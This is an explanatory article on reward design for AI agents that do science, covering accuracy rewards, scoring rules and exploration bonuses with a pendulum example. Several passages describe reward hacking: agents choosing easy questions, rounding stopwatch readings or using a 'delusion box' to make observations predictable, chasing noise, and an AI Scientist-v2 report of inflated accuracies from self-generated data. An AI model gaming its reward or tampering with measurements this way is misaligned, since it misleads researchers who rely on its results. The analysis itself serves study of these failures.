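# Reward design for an AI agent that does science: bonuses for exploration, distinction tests and real-data validation, and how they fail

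## What does a discovery agent do, and what is it rewarded for?

A discovery agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, chooses and runs experiments to test them, and revises the hypotheses based on the results. Because it picks its own experiments, it needs a way to judge which ones are worth running, and designers usually provide this as a number, the reward. The agent either learns from the reward or uses it to guide its search, and in both cases it tries to increase the reward. Reward design means choosing the reward so that increasing it also produces knowledge. It draws on statistics, the philosophy of science and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score.

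Machines of this kind have existed for about twenty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics that King and his colleagues reported in 2004 and 2009. Adam stored rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to discriminate among them, ran the experiments with its own robotic equipment and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that carry out this whole cycle. A network that predicts protein structures does not qualify, however good its predictions, because people gave it the problem, the data and the measure of success. A discovery agent does much of the work of choosing problems and gathering data, but people still provide the measure of success.

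### The loop in one chemistry project

The loop has four steps: a hypothesis, an experiment to test it, a result, and a revision that leads to the next hypothesis. OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one ran a project between March and June 2026 that went through all four. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the two companies connected the language model GPT-5.4 to Maria, a chemistry AI with its own automated laboratory, and gave the combined system the open-ended goal of improving one of several important classes of reaction.

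GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Human chemists read the few at the top and chose four for the laboratory. One proposal was that mild oxidants, such as TEMPO, would improve Chan–Lam coupling on a family of molecules where it works badly. Drug chemists use this reaction to join carbon to nitrogen. Maria turned the proposal into laboratory instructions and ran the first round, in which TEMPO stood out among ten oxidants. The system then proposed a narrower second round, which showed that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO works almost as well. Across the 10,080 reactions in the two rounds, the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists repeated 14 representative cases by hand and saw an improvement in 11. Laboratory tests confirmed two of the other three proposals and refuted the third.

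The company reported this work itself, and it has not yet been independently replicated. The yields also remain modest, with more than 60% of the reactions still giving 30% or less. Still, this is a real loop whose result could have been negative.

A later project on the same platform involved revising a plan after it failed. *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* (UA.News, based on a TechCrunch report) says that Google's model Gemini 4 Argon and Maria planned 384 experiments on a new reaction, but the decisive step, removing a nitrogen atom, did not happen as planned. Chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. One experiment without one of them had worked. The next plan replaced that ingredient, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded.

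People found the cause in that case and chose the four proposals in the other. *Embodied Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard for what it calls long-horizon autonomous discovery, requiring a system to sustain several complete cycles with minimal human help while instruments drift and uncertainty accumulates. Neither project seems to meet it. The reward matters more as a system gets closer to that standard, because fewer chemists check high-scoring proposals before the system tests them.

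### Training and search

A reward can act in two places. In search, it ranks what to try next and leaves the model unchanged. The Maria project worked this way. Stan Jastrzębski, who led it on Molecule.one's side, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that GPT-5.4 ranked its proposals on criteria such as tractability and novelty, and chemists added guidance after each of three phases. His reading of the model's reasoning log is less flattering than OpenAI's summary. By his account, the model first predicted that TEMPO probably wouldn't help and treated it as a probe for studying the mechanism. He thinks the model would probably have dropped the compound if there had been room for fewer experiments. The ranking therefore came close to discarding the discovery, which survived because experiments were cheap enough to run many of them.

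In training, the reward changes the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the moves that led to high scores more likely. *GIANTS* (2026) gives a model two earlier papers and asks it for the insight of a later paper that built on both. A second language model scores how similar the answer is to the real insight, and that score is the reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge model on pairs of papers labeled by which one drew more citations, then uses the judge's verdicts to reward another model that generates research ideas.

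If an agent receives only one score at the end of a long investigation of, say, thirty steps, it is hard to tell which steps earned it. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) therefore rewards each turn according to whether it made verifiable progress towards the findings.

The same formula can serve as a ranking rule or a training reward, but its mistakes last longer when it is used for training. A bad ranking rule wastes one campaign of experiments, and a chemist who sees an odd shortlist can remove items from it. Training on a bad reward changes the model's weights, so the resulting behavior carries over to the next problem, where nobody may be checking for it.

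### Why nobody can score the aim itself

A discovery agent aims to produce new and true knowledge, preferably about something that matters. No instrument can measure its success directly because, as *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) formally states, scientists cannot observe the true state of the world and can only choose tests that bear on it. The time these tests take varies enormously between fields. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy. Easy checking is one reason AI companies have taken to mathematics. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* describes the method behind frontier models as reinforcement learning with verifiable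 rewards, and few rewards are easier to verify than a formal proof of an open problem.

Outside mathematics, it may take decades to establish whether a general claim is true, and longer to establish whether it is important. Citations take years to accumulate, and even then they only show what a research community noticed. King lists choosing important questions, rather than merely tractable ones, among the things human scientists still do better. An agent that has to choose its next experiment cannot wait years for a reward. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) therefore calls short-term rewards that can guide experiments the missing link between machine learning and its real-world applications, and predicts that designing them will become a profession, "reward function engineers".

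In the meantime, designers use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this. The true reward *r*\* assigns every outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. It is too complex to write down, so the agent optimises an approximation, *r̂*. The paper also assumes that *r̂* reflects the designer's wishes and contains no further information about the environment, which roughly means that the designer has not foreseen the environment's particular loopholes. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. This simplification is a problem for science because, if the outcome is a reported number, an invented measurement can receive the same reward as an honest one.

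Gaming, or reward hacking, means getting a high reward in a way that does not serve the aim. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible and can earn the reward by pushing things under tables. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a similar problem in research. In a test that has not yet been peer-reviewed, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues deliberately added noise to a dataset, which made near-perfect accuracy impossible. An automated research system called AI Scientist-v2 still reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, apparently because it had at times run the analysis on data it had generated itself. The report does not establish that anyone had trained the system to maximize reported accuracy, but a reward for reported accuracy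 would have been high even though the system had discovered nothing.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who noticed it in monetary policy in the 1970s. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen even when no one acts in bad faith. Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 proposals by a score that mixes real merit and random error in equal parts, both following a bell curve. About half of the top-scoring proposal's lead will then come from error. Its merit will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, while the proposal with the most merit will be about 3.2 above. This selection effect is the mildest of several mechanisms behind the law, and it operates even before training has taught a model to produce errors that raise its score.

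King rightly counts it as an advantage of science that nature does not try to deceive us, even though experiments may be noisy. But this gives only limited protection, because the agent optimizes a score that people designed.

The agent might also improve the score as it works. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) argues that finding the right objective is itself a search, which scientists now do by manual trial and error, and presents a system that automates part of it. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) agrees that objectives have to evolve, and proposes combining several of them by consensus. It also concedes that a system that optimises its own objective needs a second objective to judge the first, and the system could game that one instead.

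### Belief as a number

Some rewards pay the agent for a change in what it believes, and for these a designer has to put belief into figures. Take a box that holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides, and draw a coin without looking. Before any toss, each hypothesis about the coin has probability 1/2. This starting probability is the prior. Now the coin lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the result, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

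P(two-headed | heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The new probability is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next toss. A second head raises it to 4/5, and a tail on any toss reduces it to zero.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains across all the hypotheses together. With *p* for the probability of each hypothesis, it is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. (Natural logarithms give nats instead; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) The box starts at exactly 1 bit. One head brings the entropy down to 0.92 bits and a second to 0.72, while a tail brings it to 0, since nothing is left to find out.

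An informative result can raise entropy. If the box had held nine fair coins and one two-headed one, the prior probability of the two-headed coin would be 1/10 and the entropy 0.47 bits. A head raises that probability to 2/11 and the entropy to 0.68 bits, leaving the observer less certain than before the toss. Designers who want to reward a fall in entropy therefore usually use the average fall over all the results an experiment might have.

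### A pendulum with two rules

Rewards are easier to compare on an example small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the agent studies a pendulum made of a small weight on a 1 m string. It can release the weight from any angle, measured between the string and the vertical, and time one full swing. Each timing has an error of 0.01 s (one standard deviation). All the data so far come from releases at less than 10 degrees.

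There are two candidate rules for the period, the time of one full swing there and back. Rule A is the school formula, 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the length of the string and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It gives 2.006 s whatever the angle.

Under Rule B, the period grows with the swing. For a small release angle θ, in radians, the period is about 2.006 × (1 + θ²/16) seconds. For large angles, a computer has to evaluate the integral in the exact formula. Rule B gives about 2.007 s at 5 degrees and 2.368 s at 90 degrees. Below 10 degrees, the two rules differ by at most 0.004 s, which is less than half the error of a single timing. Rule B is correct for an ideal pendulum up to 90 degrees, but the agent is not told this.

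A string can pull but not push, so a weight released from rest at more than 90 degrees, above the horizontal, falls straight down with the string slack until the string pulls tight. Both rules assume the weight moves along a circular arc, so neither describes this motion.

What should the agent earn its reward for? *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* writes the aim of an ideal system as a weighted mixture of better prediction, causal identification, explanation, novelty and information, under limits of cost and risk, and leaves the weights open. Its authors add that existing systems each pursue only a part of the mixture. For the pendulum, a designer has five things to choose from:

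- accurate predictions, where the agent earns more the closer its predicted period lies to the measured one;
- new territory, which pays for releasing the weight at angles that nobody has timed;
- separated hypotheses, which pays for an angle at which rules A and B predict clearly different periods;
- bold claims, where a rule earns most if it commits itself to a narrow prediction that looked improbable beforehand and the timing bears it out;
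- confirmed results, where the agent earns nothing until its rule holds on timings of a real string that played no part in making the rule.

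## What goes wrong if the agent is rewarded for accurate predictions?

Prediction accuracy is the obvious reward to try first. A computer can calculate it as soon as a measurement arrives, without relying on anyone's opinion of whether an idea is interesting. Most machine-learning models already train on some version of it.

The simplest version is squared error. If the agent predicts a period of *ŷ* seconds and the stopwatch then shows *y*, the error is

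(*y* − *ŷ*)²

and the reward is the same number with a minus sign, so that smaller errors earn more. This score uses only the agent's best guess. A forecast of 2.006 s give or take a hundredth of a second earns exactly as much as 2.006 s give or take half a second.

The logarithmic score takes the stated uncertainty into account. The agent gives a probability for every possible result, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the result that occurred:

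*S* = ln *p*(*y*)

For a continuous quantity such as time, *p* is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the score can be positive. A confident forecast scores higher than a vague one if it is right and far lower if it is wrong.

### Honest answers to any question

Statisticians call such formulas scoring rules, and the property they most want from one is that it should be proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the score a forecaster can expect if she announces the distribution *P* while believing *Q*. The rule is proper if

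*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for every *P*

so that she can never expect to gain by misreporting. It is strictly proper if every misreport costs her something.

Suppose a coin is drawn at random from a box containing one fair coin and one two-headed coin. After it lands heads once, the probability that it lands heads again is 5/6. If the reward is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result, an honest report of 5/6 scores 0.72 on average and a false claim of certainty scores 0.83, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the same false claim has an expected reward of minus infinity, because tails is still possible. Gneiting and Raftery list the logarithmic score as strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report maximizes the expected reward. They also list the Brier score, which applies squared error to the probabilities themselves. Squared error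 on a single best guess is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who misstates her uncertainty gets the same score.

During the 1970s, statisticians turned proper scoring rules into a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts. A weather forecaster has to forecast tomorrow however hard it is to predict, but a discovery agent can pick its own questions. A proper scoring rule doesn't stop the agent from picking easy ones, because propriety only concerns how different answers to the same question are scored. Gneiting and Raftery warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both faced exactly the same situations, because some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others.

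An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can earn a high reward without discovering anything. It can choose easy questions, make its surroundings or sensor readings more predictable, or predict well with a wrong explanation of the mechanism.

### Choosing easy questions

Suppose the agent accepts rule A, under which the release angle makes no difference. If it keeps timing 5-degree swings, its squared error averages about 0.0001, nearly all of it from the stopwatch. At 90 degrees, rule A's prediction is 0.362 s too short, so the squared error is about 0.13, some 1,300 times as large. The 90-degree swing would correct the agent, but it earns by far the lowest reward of any available experiment.

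An agent that is certain of rule A won't see this coming, because by its own calculation every angle is equally safe. It finds out by losing reward, and training then steers it back to small swings. An agent with doubts can see the loss in advance. If it gives rule B a probability *q*, and the two rules differ by *d* seconds at some angle, then even its best possible forecast has an expected squared error of

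0.0001 + *q*(1 − *q*)*d*²

This is largest where the rules disagree most. The table compares two agents. The first is sure of rule A and is scored on what actually happens. The second gives the two rules even odds and is scored on what it can expect beforehand.

| | 5 degrees | 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of rule A: squared error | 0.0001 | 0.13 |
| Sure of rule A: logarithmic score | 3.2 | about −650 |
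| Even odds: squared error | 0.0001 | 0.033 |
| Even odds: logarithmic score | 3.2 | 2.5 |

The undecided agent in the last row forecasts as honestly and as well as possible, but it still expects to score 0.69 nats lower by going to 90 degrees. This equals one bit, the amount of uncertainty about the two rules that the experiment would remove. As long as the stopwatch noise is the same at every angle, the expected logarithmic score always falls by exactly the expected information gain.

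An agent would accept the loss for the sake of better predictions later only if it were extremely patient or planned to move beyond small angles. Switching to rule B improves its predictions at 5 degrees by less than a thousandth of a second, so it would need roughly 140,000 small swings to make up for the loss from one large swing.

Meteorologists have a partial remedy, the skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on a simple reference such as the historical average. The agent would then earn about nothing for repeating 5-degree swings, because the average of past timings predicts them just as well. But Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, although for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting fades as independent forecasts accumulate. The agent can also seek out questions on which the reference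 does badly. It could change the length of the string by known amounts and apply rule A each time. Its predictions would easily beat the average of past timings, but it would learn nothing about large angles.

### Making the world easier to predict

If the agent writes the software that reads the stopwatch, it can improve its score by making its measurements worse. Suppose the software rounds every reading to the nearest tenth of a second. Nearly all 5-degree swings then come out at 2.0 s, so the agent predicts 2.0 s and its squared error drops from 0.0001 to zero. Shutting out drafts or steadying the support also lowers the error, so the formula rewards rounding in the same way as good laboratory practice.

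The general argument dates from 2011, when Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* described a hypothetical "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent sends an action to the outside environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the environment returns. Initially, the box passes observations through unchanged.

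They then compare idealized agents with different aims. A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns a prior weight to every computable environment and looks for observations that rule environments out. Its aim is to make the total weight of the environments still consistent with its history as small as possible by some distant date.

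Ring and Orseau argue that the prediction-seeking agent will use the box because it makes fewer errors learning that the box exists than learning everything else about the environment. Once it is confident that the box exists, it programs the box to replace the real observations, which it might still have predicted wrongly, with a predictable sequence. The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. A sequence it programmed itself can show that the box exists but not what the environment behind it is like, so if the agent used the box constantly, it would stop ruling out hypotheses.

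The paper makes clear that these are mostly arguments rather than proofs. They assume agents that are not computable and have already explored enough to know about the box. The claim about knowledge-seeking strictly covers only a version that knows its environment from the start, though according to the paper a learning version should behave similarly. The claim about prediction still seems safe, because the rounded stopwatch example needs none of these assumptions.

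The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions that make its observations as varied as possible, so in a world with real randomness it seeks out noise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this entropy-seeking design from an information-seeking design from 2013, which maximizes expected information gain. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a small grid world where a tile next to the starting point emits random signals. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. The information-seeking agent ignored the tile and explored normally, because random signals did not change its beliefs. Practical exploration bonuses can cause the same failure. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it did not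 take, which is much of what one wants from a scientific rule.

Another remedy keeps the original aim but bases the reward on the agent's model of the outside world instead of its raw observations. Tampering with the stopwatch would then gain the agent nothing, because the model would still contain the real pendulum. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach but concedes that it needs an accurate model, since errors in the model can cause worse problems than self-deception. That requirement is awkward for a discovery agent, which is supposed to find an accurate model in the first place.

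### Predicting well from the wrong mechanism

An agent may also predict accurately without learning the law that produces the data, even if it answers hard questions and does not tamper with its instruments. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested for this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

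The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law by training it a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that a model's predictions from a few examples reveal the assumptions already built into it. Under Newton's law the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, so a model that already tracked those quantities should have learned the task easily. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly.

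The team then repeated the exercise on 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all of them nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. Symbolic regression did find Newton's law in every sample when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method could recover the law from answers that reflected it.

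Vafa and colleagues found a clue to the cause when they trained models on lists of moves from the board game Othello. About 90% of the models' top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers had a model reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. A reward for predicting the next move only encourages a model to learn the distinctions that the next move depends on.

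Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbital failure to the input format. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors, and it did so only roughly. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, added noise in training so that the network learned to correct its errors, and varied how many past positions it could see. They then measured how well its internal activity encoded physical quantities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 100 past positions, the network encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse at 0.998 and the force at about 0.9. With only two, it encoded the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

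So training on prediction alone can produce something close to Newton's force. But the network with the longer memory, which in effect fitted ellipses as Kepler did, predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A reward for accuracy would have selected that network. The researchers got the Newtonian result by restricting the network to two positions, and they knew to try two because under Newton's law two positions are enough to predict the next.

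Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such tests. Vafa's team had to retrain their model to examine it, and *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues in its subtitle that "invasive adaptation corrupts latent physics". If so, the retraining could have damaged what they were looking for. Liu's method leaves the network unchanged, but it finds only quantities that the researchers already know to look for. The most important finding for reward design is that the more accurate network was further from the force law, and neither objection affects it.

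### Copernicus, Neptune and Vulcan

The history of astronomy suggests a more serious problem, which is that accuracy can favor the wrong theory for a very long time. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun. Critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth moves, an effect called stellar parallax, and nobody could see any shift. The stars are so far away that nobody measured the parallax of one until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

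When Copernicus revived the Sun-centered model in 1543, his version predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's Earth-centered one, and by common account somewhat worse, since astronomers had been adjusting Ptolemy's for centuries. It wasn't clearly simpler either. Copernicus insisted on uniform circular motion and gave up a device Ptolemy had used to imitate the planets' changing speeds, so he had to add small circles elsewhere. His model did explain the planets' backward loops in the sky as a direct result of the Earth's motion, while Ptolemy had built them in separately. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus pass through phases that Ptolemy's arrangement could not produce. But Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, also produced those phases.

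An agent rewarded for accuracy on the planetary tables of 1543 would have kept Ptolemy's Earth-centered system, because a score taken then mostly measured how much tuning each system had received. This is a real failure, but a smaller one than the two thousand years between Aristarchus's Sun-centered proposal and Bessel's measurement of stellar parallax suggest. The same reward would have led the agent to an improved Sun-centered system 84 years later, when Kepler's tables of 1627, which used elliptical orbits, proved far more accurate than the older ones.

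Better measurement can even lower the score of a partly correct theory for a time. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5, and more careful work gave 35.46, which is further from any simple fraction. Scientists learned only in the twentieth century that chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and that each isotope's mass is close to a whole number.

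In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet had to be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit was also turning faster than Newton's theory predicted, by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century. Astronomers tried the same explanation and searched for a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

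Fit to the existing data could not separate these two proposals, because in each an astronomer had adjusted a planet's mass and orbit to match the old observations. Predictions about a patch of sky that nobody had checked did separate them, and success at those predictions is also a form of accuracy. The two cases therefore support rewarding success on new questions rather than fit to data already in hand. The test took longer to settle Vulcan's case, because a defender of Newton could always suggest a smaller planet or a cloud of dust in front of it. I doubt any formula could have told astronomers beforehand which case they were in, so this difficulty isn't specific to rewards for accuracy.

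These stories also involve a selection effect, because people tell the story of Copernicus only because his idea was eventually accepted. Many new theories predict worse than the old ones because they are wrong, and a reward lenient enough to have credited Copernicus's theory in 1543 would have credited those too.

### Accuracy on someone else's questions

One natural response is to have someone else set the questions, outside the range the agent used for fitting. Suppose an examiner asks for the pendulum's period at 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Rule A's squared error then averages about 0.051, some 500 times that of rule B, and the agent can't reduce it by going back to 5 degrees. If only the examination counts, the agent loses no points for timing a 90-degree swing beforehand, and doing so is now the best way to raise its score.

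*Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) studies an agent that gathers observations about a given unknown variable and is rewarded for predicting it. The paper derives bounds on how much the agent loses by following this reward instead of maximizing information gain. A prediction reward encourages informative swings if the agent has to predict which rule is true, but discourages them if it has to predict the next timing.

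How strongly a reward for accurate predictions encourages the agent to gather evidence depends on the scoring rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert who must forecast a coin and can pay to flip it first. Under any proper scoring rule, the expert does best by reporting honestly, but the number of flips worth paying for varies from rule to rule. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic score motivates this effort best under some conditions and the logarithmic score under others. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies the same problem for a risk-averse agent whose costs the examiner does not know.

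The reply addresses the problem of easy questions but leaves others unsolved. Somebody has to think of asking about 90 degrees, and in a field where nobody knows the right rule, nobody knows where the current one fails either, so people still have to do part of the discovery. An agent can also score well with the wrong mechanism. It could time swings at twenty angles, fit a smooth curve to them and predict well at 30, 60 and 90 degrees without any idea of gravity. Its curve would be wrong on the Moon, where the same pendulum takes about two and a half times as long to swing, while rule B would need only a new value for *g*.

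An agent that controls the measuring instruments can alter the results used to score its predictions, so the examiner must use instruments the agent cannot touch. The examiner also needs new questions each time, because the agent can select whichever rule happens to fit the old ones. Finally, the examiner must be able to get the answers within a useful time. Aristarchus's critics asked a very good question, which was whether the stars appear to shift as the Earth moves, but no instrument could detect the shift for two thousand years.

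## How do exploration bonuses work, and when do they reward noise?

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions tends to stay where it already predicts well. An exploration bonus counters this by giving the agent extra reward for trying what is new, uncertain or informative, whatever the result. Reinforcement-learning researchers developed these bonuses for games and mazes where the task's own reward is so rare that an agent acting at random would hardly ever find it. A discovery agent faces much the same problem, because most experiments don't lead to a discovery.

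The designer adds the bonus to whatever the task itself pays:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The factor β sets how much the exploration bonus counts. Since the agent maximizes the sum of the task reward and the bonus, a bonus that never fades can permanently distract it from the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) therefore calls for a bonus that falls to zero once the agent understands its environment.

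### Five kinds of bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has tried something:

bonus = 1/√*N*

*N* is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this situation, including the present one. Suppose the pendulum agent sorts release angles into 10-degree bins and has timed 100 swings below 10 degrees. Another small swing earns about 0.1, and the first swing near 90 degrees earns 1. If the bins are a thousandth of a degree wide instead, almost every release is a first, and the agent can collect nearly the full bonus for a very long time without leaving the small angles. Camera images cause the same problem because no two are identical. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed the pseudo-count, which is calculated from how much the probability a predictor assigns to an observation rises after the predictor sees that observation once more.

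A prediction-error bonus pays the agent for being wrong:

bonus = (predicted result − observed result)²

This bonus is the accuracy reward with its sign reversed, on the reasoning that an agent predicts badly where it has learned little. It rewards the large swings that the accuracy reward discouraged.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Without receiving the game score, the agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the software encoded the screen. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, so an agent looking for unpredictable screens clears bricks. It also avoids losing, because a loss brings back the opening screen, which it predicts well. In a few games,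 such as IceHockey, the agents did worse than random play. The researchers suspect that the bonus often works because game designers use novelty to guide players through a game. The result may not carry over to laboratories, where nobody has arranged the novelty to guide the agent.

Learning progress pays for the fall in error instead of the error itself:

bonus = error before the update − error after the update

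The agent earns it only where more data makes its predictions better.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, pays for control:

bonus = max *I*(action; next observation)

*I* stands for mutual information, the average amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the action. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the actions. An agent confined to releases below 10 degrees has almost no empowerment over the stopwatch, because the angle changes the period by less than the timing error. With releases up to 90 degrees, it can shift the period by 0.36 s, 36 times the timing error, which gives it roughly three bits of empowerment. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to keep large swings available, but it is just as large after the agent has learned rule B as before.

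Information gain pays for the expected fall in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

bonus = *H*(before) − expected *H*(after)

*H* is the entropy over the hypotheses. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure of an experiment in 1956. With it as the reward, the undecided pendulum agent earns one bit for a 90-degree swing, whereas it lost one bit under the logarithmic score.

### The noisy television

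If an agent exploring a maze is rewarded for prediction errors, it can earn the bonus forever by standing in front of a television that shows random static, because nobody can predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem with noise emerged the same year.

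One early defense against noise was to encode only the features of the screen that the agent's actions can affect, which would exclude ordinary static. Burda and colleagues showed a limit of this defense by giving the agent a remote control for a television in its maze. Each press changed the picture unpredictably, so the noise depended on the agent's actions. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still solved the maze eventually. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) also distinguishes noise that belongs to certain places from noise that the agent causes. The second kind is the bigger worry for a discovery agent, because it can make laboratory measurements erratic in many ways.

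Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, state the problem formally. They split each observation into a part that follows from the situation and the action, and a remainder that depends on neither:

*o* = *g*(*s*, *a*) + ε

Prediction error is the sum of the error from the agent's ignorance of *g* (epistemic uncertainty) and the error from the randomness of ε (aleatoric uncertainty). More data can reduce only the first.

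Suppose the agent can switch on a fan that shakes the pendulum's support, so that timings scatter by half a second. The table shows the size of each bonus for an agent that has timed 100 small swings and still considers the two rules equally likely.

| Bonus | Another 5-degree swing | First 90-degree swing | Hundredth 5-degree swing with the fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
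| Prediction error (s²) | 0.0001 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress (s²) | about 0 | 0.033 | about 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.002 | 1 | about 0 |

With a prediction-error bonus, the agent earns most by leaving the fan on. After one or two large swings have established that rule B is correct, the 90-degree swing earns a bonus of only 0.0001, while the fan still earns 0.25. The visit count avoids this problem here because it counts settings of the apparatus. If it counted stopwatch readings instead, the fan would keep earning bonuses by producing unfamiliar readings.

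Learning progress was the first proposed cure. Schmidhuber suggested it in 1991, and in 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built a version that divides a robot's possible sensations and movements into regions and tracks how fast the error is falling in each. Static pays nothing because the error never falls. Hou and colleagues gave the idea a recent form. A main network predicts the next observation, and a second network estimates how large the main network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

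*r* = expected log error before the update − log error now

The method uses a second network because comparing single predictions gives a result that fluctuates and can be negative even when the agent has learned something. In tests with added noise on handwritten digits, a 3D maze and Atari games, the bonus settled faster than the other bonuses tested. Agents using it also explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games.

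The paper also describes the bonus as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but its theorem shows only that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. A large bonus therefore does not guarantee a large gain. The proof also assumes bell-shaped noise of the same size everywhere, and the researchers say they find other cases hard to analyze. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) goes further and calls learning progress an abstract target that nobody has defined, for which prediction error and its rate of change are both proxies. An agent that controls its own model could game such a proxy by starting with absurd predictions and collecting the bonus for correcting them.

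Other researchers keep prediction error as the bonus but try to remove the part caused by noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* subtracts the variance the model expects. Once the model had learned how much the fan shakes the timings, the bonus for the fan would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

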